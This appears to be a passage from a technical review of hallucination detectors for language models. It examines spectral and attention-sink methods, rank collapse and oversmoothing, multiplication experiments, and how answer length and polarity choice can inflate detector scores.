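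EigenScore measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. In the version that *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) describes, the model answers the prompt ten times, and the score is a log-determinant computed from the ten final-token representations. A high score means that the answers differ, which suggests that the model is unsure. EigenScore has no direct connection to oversmoothing within an input, because it compares separate answers rather than the tokens of one input.

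*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) uses a detector, EigenTrack, to track how the spectrum of a model's representations changes as the model generates text. For each generated token, EigenTrack joins the representations from several layers into one vector, and it collects these vectors in a sliding window. It then computes 22 numbers from the eigenvalues of the window's covariance matrix, including the entropy of the eigenvalues and the gaps between them. A small recurrent network processes these numbers in order and outputs the probability that the model is confabulating.

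Ettori created false answers by pairing passages from HaluEval with unrelated questions, and used a language model to check the results. The best version of EigenTrack reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. However, EigenTrack could have learned to detect questions that don't fit their passages, which is easier than detecting false answers to sensible questions.

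Ettori's interpretation also describes the opposite of rank collapse. In factual answers, a few strong directions stand out from the background. In false ones, the spectrum is flatter and closer to that of random noise, so its entropy is higher. Rank collapse during confabulation would make token representations more alike and shrink their variation, but it doesn't imply that this variation would become more noise-like.

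### What the scores show

The AUROC ranges come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| Detector | Trained on labelled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | No | 0.49–0.59 |
| Log-determinant of each head | Yes | 0.69–0.85 |
| LapEigvals | Yes | 0.69–0.89 |
| SinkProbe | Yes | 0.76–0.90 |
| EigenTrack | Yes | 0.82–0.94 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.33–0.58 |

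The first three rows are from experiments by Binkowski and colleagues (2025). The EigenScore figures are from *MMD-Flagger* by Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025), who tested three models on MUCH, a multilingual benchmark. They also used the Laplacian features in a method that needs no labels, and its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.74. The features can therefore be much less useful without a classifier trained on similar questions.

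SinkProbe was the best of seven attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead was usually small. The median improvement over the next best method was about 1.1%, and in at least 15 of the 23 wins the lead was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated splits of the data. Experimental setup can affect scores much more than this. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the attention score, which involves no training, had an AUROC of 0.53 in the 2025 paper and 0.68 in the 2026 one.

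The comparison included no simple baseline, such as the answer's probability or length. Yet in the HaluEval data that *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) analysed, short answers were almost never false and long ones almost always were. SinkProbe's results therefore don't show whether sinks provide any information that simpler measures would miss.

SinkProbe scored 0.84 to 0.88 on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, but only 0.76 to 0.80 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test. LookbackLens, a detector that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far, showed the same pattern. If false answers came mainly from failing to use the input, SinkProbe should work best when the input contains the answer. The datasets differ in other ways too, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the detectors mainly pick up information lost from the context.

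Part of the signal also arises after the model starts answering. SinkProbe improved markedly when it used the top five sink scores per head instead of the top two, and the lower-ranked sinks were often in the answer. A false answer could therefore change the attention pattern without having been caused by it.

The attention score can detect false answers that the model did not produce. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote sentences such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", changed the number in some of them, and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. Because the model had not produced the false answers, no breakdown in its processing could have caused them. The attention score still reached an AUROC of 0.86 for the largest errors in multiplication and 0.75 for the largest errors in historical dates.

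When Yeats and colleagues mixed multiplication, history and counting questions, these figures fell to 0.60 for the attention score and 0.57 for the hidden score. Both scores detected irrelevant answers much better, at 0.96 and 0.94, but were lower for incoherent answers than for correct ones. Comparing each answer with versions containing a slightly different number raised the AUROC for factual errors in the mixed set to 0.89 and 0.96, even when the errors were small. Differences between subjects had hidden the information about factual errors.

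Cause and effect could also run in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis proposes. When the model knows nothing about a person, a head that normally retrieves facts about people may attend to the sink, as idle heads do, because the fact is missing. Binkowski and colleagues' 2026 results fit this only partly. They found that the most informative sinks tended to have large value vectors, whereas an idle head would use a small one. They describe sink scores as "a correlational signal" and propose interventions as the next step.

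### Interventions on sinks

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) came close to the required experiment in *BOS Summary*. While the model processes the prompt, they let the opening marker attend to every other token at one layer, so that its representation summarises the prompt. This weakens the sink and shifts attention towards the prompt's content. They measured confabulation in four models that process images and text, using POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in an image. Accuracy was between 0.4 percentage points lower and 1.2 points higher than when the models were prompted to reason step by step. On M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about images, it was 1.4 to 2.3 points higher.

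A weaker sink barely changed the rate of confabulation on POPE. Even a large improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the modification also gave later tokens a new source of information about the prompt.

*SinkTrack* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) reports larger effects from writing information about the context into the opening marker's representation at every fifth layer. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 21.6% on SQuAD2.0, which includes questions the model should decline because the passage doesn't answer them. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy on M3CoT rose from 44.1% to 66.9%. But when Zhu and colleagues ran SinkTrack on M3CoT with the same model, it scored 62.7%, while step-by-step prompting alone scored 63.0%. Most of the original gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline. On POPE, they found that SinkTrack scored between 0.4 points worse and 1.6 points better than step-by-step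 prompting.

SinkTrack also keeps attention on the sink and changes what the sink contains, so its success would not show that sinks cause confabulation. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists some methods that reduce false descriptions of images by moving attention away from sinks, and others that reduce them by preserving or reusing sinks. If both approaches work, the amount of attention on sinks is unlikely to be the main cause of the false descriptions.

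Some interventions also do harm. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports that changing the attention weights in LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that describes images, raised two measures of repeated word pairs by 57% and 64%. An intervention that disrupts the model this much cannot isolate the role of sinks. *SAGE* (2026) finds that sink tokens such as punctuation marks often come just before errors in image descriptions. This is consistent with sinks causing the errors, but a model also selects what to mention next at a sentence boundary, which could explain the errors instead.

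All these experiments supply the answer, or the evidence for it, in the prompt, so they don't test whether weakening sinks would reduce false answers from memory. They also don't measure whether token representations became easier to distinguish, so they can't show that any improvement came from less mixing.

### Explanations that do not need collapse

A rival explanation for confabulation is that training and grading reward guessing. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right can expect 0.2 points from a guess and nothing from declining. Developers who train or select models on such scores favour models that guess. If tests instead deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would earn an average of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points, and any less certain guess would lose points.

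Training on ordinary text adds to the problem because it teaches a model to complete a sentence about an obscure person's birthday with a plausible date, even though the model can't work out the real date from general patterns. On this account, a model that lacks a fact and is encouraged to guess can give a false answer even when information about the question flows through it intact.

A second account is that models have internal features that track whether an entity is familiar, and a well-known name could activate such a feature even when the model hasn't learned the fact in question. For example, a model might recognise Marie Curie's name, lack the fact of who taught her chemistry, and answer anyway because the name is familiar. This is consistent with earlier research, cited by Binkowski and colleagues in 2025, reporting that models can internally "know when they do not know". Researchers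 could test the account by strengthening or weakening the feature and checking whether the model switches between answering and declining.

These accounts can explain why attention-based detectors work. An unfamiliar name could change which heads are active, and a classifier would learn the difference even if no collapse had occurred. They also explain why a model answers at all when it lacks a fact, which the collapse hypothesis does not explain.

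Collapse could help explain a narrower group of errors, those in which the model has the information but fails to use it. Comparing several answers to the same prompt won't isolate these errors. If the model answers immediately, the representation that produces the first word is identical every time, so whether the answer is right or wrong depends only on random sampling.

A better test would use two wordings of the same question, one that the model reliably answers correctly and one that it reliably gets wrong. Researchers could check whether the final token in the failing version still carries information about the person and the fact requested. They could then replace only the attention contribution from the person's name with the one from the successful version. If this corrected the answer, and a similar replacement for an unrelated token had no effect, the model probably failed because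 information from the name didn't reach the final token properly. To attribute that failure to collapse, they would also need to show that the name's representation had become harder to distinguish from those of other people's names.

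## Testing the explanation on reasoning errors and overall ability

Reasoning errors are harder than lost facts to connect to collapse, because many steps can lie between the question and the answer. Reasoning is brittle if a model that solves a problem fails on a longer or reworded version of it, or if one wrong step leads to errors in the steps that follow.

Suppose a model correctly works out that Ann, who has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5, has 7 left. If the model fails once the story includes twenty more purchases, attention dispersion or representational collapse could be responsible, since both grow with length. Collapse makes different inputs look alike, so it could also explain answers that change too little when the question changes. For example, if Ann instead gives away all but 5 pens, the correct answer is 5, but the model might still answer 7. Collapse doesn't explain why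 a model would give different answers to two wordings with the same meaning, unless the new wording moves a key fact to a position from which less information reaches the final token.

Errors can also spread without collapse. Once a model has written "3 × 4 = 14", later tokens can attend to that line, and correct arithmetic based on it gives a wrong answer. To explain that answer, collapse would have to account for the first mistake or the model's failure to detect it.

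### Long multiplication

The most direct evidence comes from multiplying long numbers without written working. Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Seq-VCR*, observed that the entropy of the token representations' spectrum drops in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small on such problems. They suspected that this keeps the model from storing carries and partial results. Their remedy, also called Seq-VCR, adds a penalty to the training loss:

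$$\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\Big(\lambda_1\max\big(0,\,1-\sqrt{C_{i,kk}}\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{k'\neq k}C_{i,kk'}^2\Big)$$

$C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the *d*-entry vectors at position *i*, computed over the examples in a training batch, and *T* is the number of positions. The first term pushes each entry to vary between examples, and the second discourages entries from varying together. Arefin and colleagues also tried placing two pause tokens, which carry no information, between the question and the answer to give the model more room to compute. These are the percentages of products that the fine-tuned model got exactly right:

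| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 | 0 |
| Pause tokens | 28 | 0 |
| Seq-VCR | 52 | 0 |
| Seq-VCR and pause tokens | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Written working | 100 | 100 |

The penalty applies only during training, so the two models with pause tokens have the same architecture and do the same amount of computation when they answer. Yet on five-digit problems, the model trained without the penalty scores 0% and the one trained with it scores 99.5%. The network can therefore represent a solution that standard training did not find.

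It is less clear that the penalty works by preventing collapse. Seq-VCR alone also raised the entropy of the middle layers, but accuracy on five-digit problems stayed at zero. The penalty worked when Arefin and colleagues applied it to the first layer or the last two, but not to the layers in between, where entropy drops. They note that those layers may need different settings. The penalty also compares different examples at the same position, not different tokens within an example. A model could therefore minimize the penalty even if all the tokens in each example had the same representation, which would be complete rank collapse.

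The drop in entropy may not be specific to multiplication either. Arefin and colleagues found it in pretrained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In those models, it resembles the compression valley that massive activations produce on ordinary text. Their entropy formula does not centre the vectors or exclude the first token.

The benefit was much smaller on other material. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, accuracy was 19.1% with standard fine-tuning, 20.2% with Seq-VCR and pause tokens, and 43.7% with written-out reasoning steps. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on web text, the penalty raised the entropy by 3% to 5% and left prediction error about the same.

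*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) explains the same failure without appealing to collapse. Each digit of a product depends on a running sum of the digit products for that column plus the carry. For 12 × 34, the tens column has 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model must write 0 and carry 1. In longer products, the middle columns combine the most digits. A two-layer transformer trained on four-digit problems learned the outer digits but never the middle ones. Both it and a 12-layer model got fewer than 1% of products right.

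Bai and colleagues then added a training target that required some attention heads to predict the running sum. The two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. Another two-layer model, trained with written steps that were gradually removed, reached 100%. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier tokens, where the second layer could retrieve them. They conclude that standard training gets stuck in a solution that lacks these long-range connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the failure to the format in which the digits are presented, and reports that 321 parameters are enough if the digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid.

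The collapse account could still describe part of what happens during learning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked a measure of effective rank while small models learned eight tasks. Rank fell first, most in the layers nearest the output. After the models acquired a skill, rank recovered in the middle layers, as Arefin and colleagues would expect, but stayed low in the final layer. The recovery might have made the skill possible or resulted from it.

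### Effective rank in written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning could also suffer a collapse along the text, in which successive tokens at one layer become more alike. The theorems about depth don't cover this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Student Guides Teacher*, looked for it in Qwen3-4B as it solved problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They took the final hidden states in a sliding window of 64 tokens and computed an effective rank from the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The table gives the average drop between the first 500 tokens of a solution and the last 500:

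| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 4.8% | 19.7% |
| Over 5,000 tokens | 13.1% | 27.0% |

Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since short wrong solutions lost more rank than long correct ones. But the comparison mixes different questions, and wrong solutions come disproportionately from harder ones. A wrong solution may also end in repetition, which would lower the rank because the text is less varied. A stronger comparison would use right and wrong attempts at the same question and measure the rank before the first error. The researchers also contrast the measured rank with the model's 2,560 dimensions, but 64 centred vectors can span at most 63 dimensions.

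They then tried to reverse the collapse. They cut a failed solution at several points and had a different small model propose eight-token continuations. They inserted the continuation whose representation lay furthest outside the first model's main directions, then let the first model continue. Among problems that the model had failed on its first, deterministic attempt, the share solved at least once in 16 samples rose from 38.5% to 76.9% on AIME 2024 and from 35.3% to 70.6% on AIME 2025. These percentages match 5 and 10 problems out of 13 for 2024, and 6 and 12 out of 17 for 2025.

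Most of this gain doesn't depend on unusual directions. A comparison method restarted from the same points but chose continuations with a model that scores reasoning steps. Its results matched 9 of 13 and 10 of 17, leaving a difference of three problems. On MATH-500, a larger set, ordinary sampling scored 33.7%, choosing with the scoring model 41.0%, and choosing unusual continuations 45.9%.

Other experiments suggest that hidden states often still contain the needed information when the written reasoning is wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took hidden states from individual tokens in a written solution and inserted them, at the same layer, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this often produced the correct answer even when the written solution was wrong. Some of these successes could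 be luck, because each solution has many states to try. But *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found that a linear classifier can separate the states that recover the answer from those that don't, so the two groups remained distinct.

Making some representations more alike can help. *Right Makes Might* (2026) trained a model to align the hidden states of different correct solutions at the point where it commits to an answer, and the model's accuracy improved. This training aligned separate attempts rather than the tokens within one attempt, so it doesn't test oversmoothing directly.

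There is still little evidence on rank during reasoning. Looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, would be good models to study next because they satisfy Dovonon and colleagues' assumption that weights are identical at every layer, which is unrealistic for most transformers. Researchers could record the deviation from the mean after each loop and check whether accuracy falls when the deviation falls.

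### Spectral signatures of valid proofs

Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, tested whether the spectrum can separate valid proofs from invalid ones. Seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters read 454 proofs written for the proof checker Lean. For each layer, Noël averaged the attention matrices over heads, made the result symmetric and treated it as a graph. The eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian are patterns over the tokens, ordered from smooth to rough. In the smoothest pattern all tokens have the same value, and in the roughest ones strongly linked tokens differ sharply. The high-frequency energy ratio is the share of the representations' squared size that falls in the rougher half:

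$$\text{HFER} = \frac{\sum_{m>N/2}\lVert \hat x_m\rVert^2}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\lVert \hat x_m\rVert^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and $\hat x_m$ is the part of the representations that follows pattern *m*. Valid proofs had lower ratios. With the layer, measure and threshold chosen on separate data, accuracy was 83% to 86%, compared with about 57% for always guessing "invalid".

The main problem is that, under the original labels, humans had written all 154 valid proofs and models had written all 300 invalid ones. Noël then examined model-written proofs that Lean had rejected but the spectral method had classed as valid, and relabelled 33 to 51 of them per model as valid. Correcting labels only where they disagree with a method raises the method's measured accuracy. Even with the new labels, a detector that only recognised human authorship would be 89% to 93% accurate.

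Two controls address this. One compared 16 relabelled proofs with 16 faulty ones, all written by models. The Fiedler value, which measures how well connected the attention graph is, separated the two groups, but the other measures did not reliably separate them. In the other control, Noël deleted steps from 40 human proofs or replaced lemmas with wrong ones. The ratio in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B rose clearly, from 0.331 to 0.378, but removing a step also makes a text less coherent.

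The most useful result comes from choosing among 16 proofs that a model had written for each theorem, because differences in authorship can't explain it. With Llama 3.1 8B, a random choice was right 22.4% of the time, the proof with the highest probability 29.8%, and the one with the lowest ratio 34.2%. Combining probability and the ratio gave 37.1%. The spectrum therefore seems to add something to the model's confidence, at least for formal proofs. On informal solutions, accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for always guessing the more common label. On a balanced set of 106, it was 68.4%.

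These results don't support oversmoothing as the cause of bad reasoning. If it were the cause, the invalid proofs should have had smoother representations, but the valid proofs did, along with better-connected attention. The direction also varied by layer in the test with altered proofs, where a separate smoothness measure was higher for the faulty versions at layer 6 and lower at the last layer. In the main experiment, the models only read the proofs and did not make the errors themselves.

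These signals can also vary with the task. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicts correctness from how hidden states change between layers and tokens. It reports that written reasoning affected this signal most on pure computation and less on questions that also required specialist knowledge.

### Models that smooth less and models that smooth more

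Researchers have also changed the amount of smoothing and measured general performance. An early example is the 2022 work of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who described attention as a low-pass filter. They split each attention matrix into an even average and a remainder, and let every head learn a factor ω that strengthens the remainder:

$$\hat A = \tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + (1+\omega)\left(A-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)$$

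In the earlier example of two tokens at 10 and 6, setting ω to 0.5 makes attention shrink their difference to 0.9 times its size instead of 0.6 times, and leaves their mean unchanged. This correction and a related one for the token representations raised the accuracy of several image models by up to 1.1%.

Noguchi and Kawahara (2025), in *Wavy Transformer*, start from the observation that a standard attention layer resembles heat spreading through a material until the temperature is even. They replace this with the equation for a wave. Each token has a state *X* and a velocity *Y*, and a layer with step size τ updates both:

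$$Y^{l+1} = Y^l + \tau(A-I)X^l, \qquad X^{l+1} = X^l + \tau Y^{l+1}$$

The velocity carries forward the change made by the previous layer. If the two tokens start with zero velocity and τ = 1, their difference goes from 4 to 2.4, −0.16, −2.66 and −4.09 over four layers, while repeated averaging would give 2.4, 1.44, 0.86 and 0.52. The tokens are almost identical after two layers, but the velocity has preserved their difference, so it returns. The oscillation is steady only if the attention matrix stays the same from layer to layer, and real attention matrices change. Noguchi and Kawahara report consistent improvements on language, image and graph tasks with few extra parameters, including in versions that mix the wave update with the standard one.

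*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* reports improvements from a change in the opposite direction. It replaces the attention matrix *P* in some heads with *I* − *P*, so that these heads output the difference between a token's own value and the attention-weighted average. In the two-token example, a standard head changes both the mean and the difference. A Laplacian head with a skip connection leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the difference by 1 + 0.4*h*, where *h* again stands for the value weights. A negative *h* therefore brings the tokens together, while a positive *h* pushes them apart. The trained models ended up smoother.

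Laplacian heads improved language models at all three sizes tested, with the same number of parameters and training data. With Laplacian heads throughout, prediction error fell from 0.8775 to 0.8741 bits per byte at 135 million parameters and from 0.6850 to 0.6790 at 1.45 billion. Fewer principal components captured 99% of the variance in token representations within a text, while a larger share of the variance lay between tokens with different next words, which is the distinction needed for prediction.

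More smoothing did not always improve results. On ImageNet, accuracy was 81.45% for the standard model, 82.73% with 3 of 12 heads replaced and 82.32% with all 12 replaced. On an image segmentation task, the score was 30.3 with no heads replaced, 32.1 with 3 of 6 replaced and 30.0 with all 6 replaced.

Laplacian heads increase smoothing and the 2022 correction reduces it, yet both improve performance. The total amount of smoothing is therefore a poor guide to a model's ability. Which differences a model removes seems to matter more. Both designs also let a layer adjust the differences between tokens more independently of what the tokens share, which could explain why both help.

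### Less collapse, easier training or extra capacity

An anti-collapse method could improve a model by reducing collapse, making it easier to train, or adding capacity. Added capacity is the easiest explanation to rule out, by comparing models with equal parameters and computation. Laplacian heads don't change the number of parameters, and the Seq-VCR penalty adds none to the final model because it is used only during training. The Wavy Transformer carries a second vector for every token, so a fair comparison would give the standard model a second vector too, without the wave equation. Gated attention may also add capacity, since part of its benefit comes from an extra non-linear step.

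To separate the effects of collapse from those of ease of training, researchers would have to change one while holding the other fixed. They could take a model that has learned multiplication with Seq-VCR and train it further with a penalty that lowers the entropy again. If it still multiplied correctly, low entropy would have been an obstacle to learning the method but not to using it. They could also measure the entropy in the model that Bai and colleagues trained to predict running sums. High accuracy with low entropy would count strongly against the collapse explanation.

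Hofmann and Mäder (2026) come closest to such a separation in *Force without transmission*. They trained language models with about 10 million parameters, then multiplied the skip connections by a factor that they gradually lowered from 1 to 0.02. The token representations collapsed, and the loss rose to nearly that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency, as in the Post-Norm collapse. The researchers then resumed training from saved copies of the collapsed networks. With the skip connections still weak, adding a loss term that rewards higher rank never repaired the collapse, even when its gradient was about a tenth as large as the main task's.

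The query and key weights had to change, but almost no gradient reached them, because moving attention from one token to another makes no difference when all tokens are alike. Restoring the skip connections to full strength increased that gradient by a factor of about 10 million or more before any weight had changed. In most networks the rank was still low at that point and recovered only with further training. Stronger skip connections can therefore help by improving gradients first, which can then lead to higher rank.

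After the skip connections were restored, rank recovered in 42 networks, but all of them still had a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than healthy networks at the same step. Some of that gap may reflect training time lost during the collapse. Even so, a higher rank alone does not show that a model works better.

### The argument from current models

The strongest current models prove new mathematical theorems and write large, working programs. The best systems solve 99.2% of MiniF2F, the set of competition problems from which Noël drew the proofs. Their ability would be hard to explain if averaging in deep transformers limited reasoning in general. It is good evidence that skip connections, normalisation and training prevent collapse from being such a limit.

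It is weaker evidence about what happens in a single pass through the layers. A model that writes out its reasoning turns each result into a token, and that token enters the first layer again as a fresh vector. A solution of 10,000 tokens can contain far more sequential steps than the network has layers. Many systems also run programs, check their proofs or make several attempts. A model could solve very hard problems this way even if it were limited in how many steps it can do in one pass.

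A test for such a limit would make models answer immediately, add dependent steps while keeping prompt length fixed, and compare otherwise similar models of different depths. If oversmoothing were the cause, extra layers would eventually stop helping or do harm. In Arefin and colleagues' tests on arithmetic expressions and number sequences, accuracy rose with depth for every training method, but those models had only four to six layers. For multiplication, going from 2 layers to 12 made no difference under standard training, while a 2-layer model succeeded with a better training target.

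## Checking a spectral detector for false signals

A detector can score well because it responds to something that merely accompanies false answers, such as their length. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura examine this problem for detectors based on the spectra of attention matrices. They use three sets of questions with labelled answers: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Length is the first thing to check because it can also distort the other checks.

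### Length

Answer length in tokens predicted whether an answer was false with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA, in samples of 300 answers from each dataset. False answers were usually longer on HaluEval and tended to be shorter on the other two. Any feature that tracks length will therefore seem to detect false answers on HaluEval.

Attention features depend on text length because the weights in each row add up to 1. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the *i*th token gives itself a weight of 1/*i*. The attention score of Sriramanan and colleagues averages the logarithms of these weights. It is therefore −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.64 for one of 100, even though the head spreads its attention evenly in both.

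The spectrum of a text's token representations depends on its length because a longer text supplies more vectors. The hidden score contains a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. EigenTrack compares eigenvalues with those of random noise, and the expected spread of the noise eigenvalues also changes with the number of tokens.

Features of the model's output are the least affected by answer length. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities hardly depends on length, but the highest entropy in an answer tends to rise as the answer gets longer.

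Dividing a feature by some power of the length does not reliably remove its correlation with length. In GPT-2, one eigenvalue feature had a correlation of 0.78 with length, and dividing it by the square root of the length changed the correlation to −0.61.

Comparing answers of similar length is safer. Suppose 45 of 50 long answers are false, but only 5 of 50 short ones are. A detector that outputs only "long" or "short" has an overall AUROC of 0.90, counting ties as half. Its AUROC within each group is 0.5, because it gives every answer in the group the same score. Now suppose a second detector also ranks all long answers above all short ones, but has an AUROC of 0.70 within each group. Its overall AUROC is 0.94, only slightly higher than the first detector's, even though it can help identify false answers among those of similar length and the first cannot.

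Dahlem and colleagues turn this comparison into a single number, the length-controlled AUROC:

1. Sort the answers into length bands with equal numbers of answers. Use the fewest bands that leave at least 25 pairs of a true and a false answer in each, and almost no correlation between score and length within any band.
2. Within each band, fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, and keep only what the line does not explain.
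3. Compute the AUROC in each band and average the results, giving more weight to bands with more pairs:

$$\text{AUROC}_{LC}=\sum_b w_b\,\text{AUROC}_b,\qquad w_b=\frac{f_b\,t_b}{\sum_{b'}f_{b'}\,t_{b'}}$$

Here $f_b$ and $t_b$ are the numbers of false and true answers in band *b*. In the example, the two detectors now score 0.5 and 0.70. These scores are less precise, because only 450 of the 2,500 pairs of a true and a false answer come from the same band.

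Controlling for length lowered the scores by up to 0.28. Scores fell by about 0.09 for features of token representations and by almost nothing for output entropy. Dahlem and colleagues report that their own attention features kept AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84, but this range covers only the better results. In their main comparison, which uses four small models (GPT-2, Pythia-160M, BERT and Flan-T5), only 15 of the 45 scores for these features reach 0.62. Eleven of those 15 are on HaluEval and none are on TruthfulQA.

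Length control also works least well on HaluEval. Its true and false answers overlap only in a limited range of middle lengths, so the comparison depends on answers in that range. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that combined the features had a length-controlled AUROC of 0.72 on HaluEval, 0.61 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on MedHallu.

Among published detectors, the hidden score performed best under the same control. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.72 and matched or beat the other methods, including the researchers' own attention features, in most of the model and dataset combinations to which it applied. The attention score ranged from 0.52 to 0.77, and a version of EigenTrack from 0.50 to 0.63. That version replaced EigenTrack's recurrent network with a linear classifier, so its low scores may understate the original's performance. Dahlem and colleagues did not run LapEigvals.

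A simpler check is to report results for answer length as a competing detector. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) did this for short factual questions. With Mistral 7B, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over three datasets, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.697 for effective rank. Both spectral measures correlated strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89 in the two models tested).

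Length can also be a legitimate warning sign, because a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays. Length alone predicted false statements with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and the type of question raised it only to 0.858. In such a case, a user could reasonably act on length, which can be measured without a spectral detector.

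*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found a dataset in which the share of false answers rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Even on that dataset, length did not explain the performance of every method tested.

Reporting results by length band makes it easy to see whether a detector is relying on length. The detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), which reads a model's internal states, had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters of the length range. *D-Score* (2026) leaves the equivalent test to future work for its spectral detector, whose score can never exceed the number of tokens.

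### Polarity

Polarity is whether a high or a low value of a diagnostic indicates failure. It can be fixed in advance only if failures always move the diagnostic in the same direction. Dahlem and colleagues argue that attention can fail in two opposite ways. In a bottleneck, attention concentrates on a few tokens and gives little weight to the rest of the context. In diffuse attention, it spreads so widely that the relevant tokens contribute little.

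Their measure of both faults is conductance. Each token becomes two nodes, one that gives attention and one that receives it, and the attention weights are the links between them. For a group of nodes *S*,

$$\phi(S)=\frac{\text{link weight between } S \text{ and the other nodes}}{\text{smaller of the two sides' total link weight}}$$

The head's conductance is the lowest value of this ratio over all possible groups of tokens. For example, four tokens under a causal mask can be split into the first two and the last two. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the links that cross the split have a total weight of 1.17. The smaller side has a total link weight of 2.83, so the ratio for this split is 1.17 / 2.83, or 0.41. If each token instead divides its attention equally between itself and the token before it, the crossing weight is only 0.5 and the ratio falls to 0.14.

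The gap widens as the text gets longer. For splits between earlier and later tokens, evenly spread attention gives at least 0.2, however long the text. Attention limited to the last 10 tokens gives at most 0.02 for a split halfway through a text of 1,000 tokens.

Checking every group would take far too long on real inputs, so researchers estimate conductance from singular values. They first divide each column of the attention matrix by the square root of the total attention that its token receives. If $\sigma_2$ is the second-largest singular value of the result, the Cheeger inequality states that

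$$\frac{\phi^2}{2}\le 1-\sigma_2\le 2\phi$$

A $\sigma_2$ close to 1 therefore guarantees a bottleneck. The bounds are loose, though: a conductance of 0.1 allows $1-\sigma_2$ to be anything from 0.005 to 0.2. (The squares of these singular values are the eigenvalues in the token-difference spectrum of Viganò and colleagues.)

On HaluEval, an average of 47.5% of the false answers fell in the third of answers with the lowest conductance, which suggests bottlenecks. On MedHallu, 45.1% fell in the third with the highest conductance, which suggests diffuse attention. On TruthfulQA, the false answers were spread almost evenly across the thirds. The gap between true and false answers was much larger on HaluEval. In Pythia-160M, the average conductance of false answers was 2.6 standard deviations below that of true ones on HaluEval, but only 0.3 above it on MedHallu.

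These figures fit the theory of two faults, but answer length could also explain them. False answers are longer on HaluEval and shorter on MedHallu, so if estimated conductance falls as answers get longer, length alone would reverse the polarity. We can't use the main length-controlled scores to decide between these explanations, because Dahlem and colleagues report each score in whichever direction makes it higher. When they compared length bands within a dataset, the polarity was consistent in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

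As another control, the researchers compared each attention matrix with randomised versions that kept the total attention each token received. Measured relative to these versions, conductance had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57, while $\sigma_2$ still had 0.72 to 0.80. Conductance therefore seems to reflect mainly how much attention each token receives, and a sink score measures that more directly.

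Scores other than conductance also reverse. In the experiments of Viganò and colleagues, the attention score's average prediction rejection ratio was slightly positive on question answering, but its ratios on two summarisation sets were −0.37 and −1.00, so discarding the summaries it rated least certain left a worse collection. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) measured how much a model's activations varied over ten sampled answers. This measure had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, but 0.27 on TruthfulQA. They suggest that models repeat popular myths confidently, so their activations vary little.

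Choosing the polarity with the test labels can hide such reversals. The reported score is then the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which is never below 0.5. With 25 true and 25 false answers, a useless score would average about 0.57 under this rule, and with 250 of each, about 0.52. Picking the best of many layers or features inflates the figure further. Dahlem and colleagues state that they choose polarity this way and that their scores show signal strength, not the accuracy of a usable detector.

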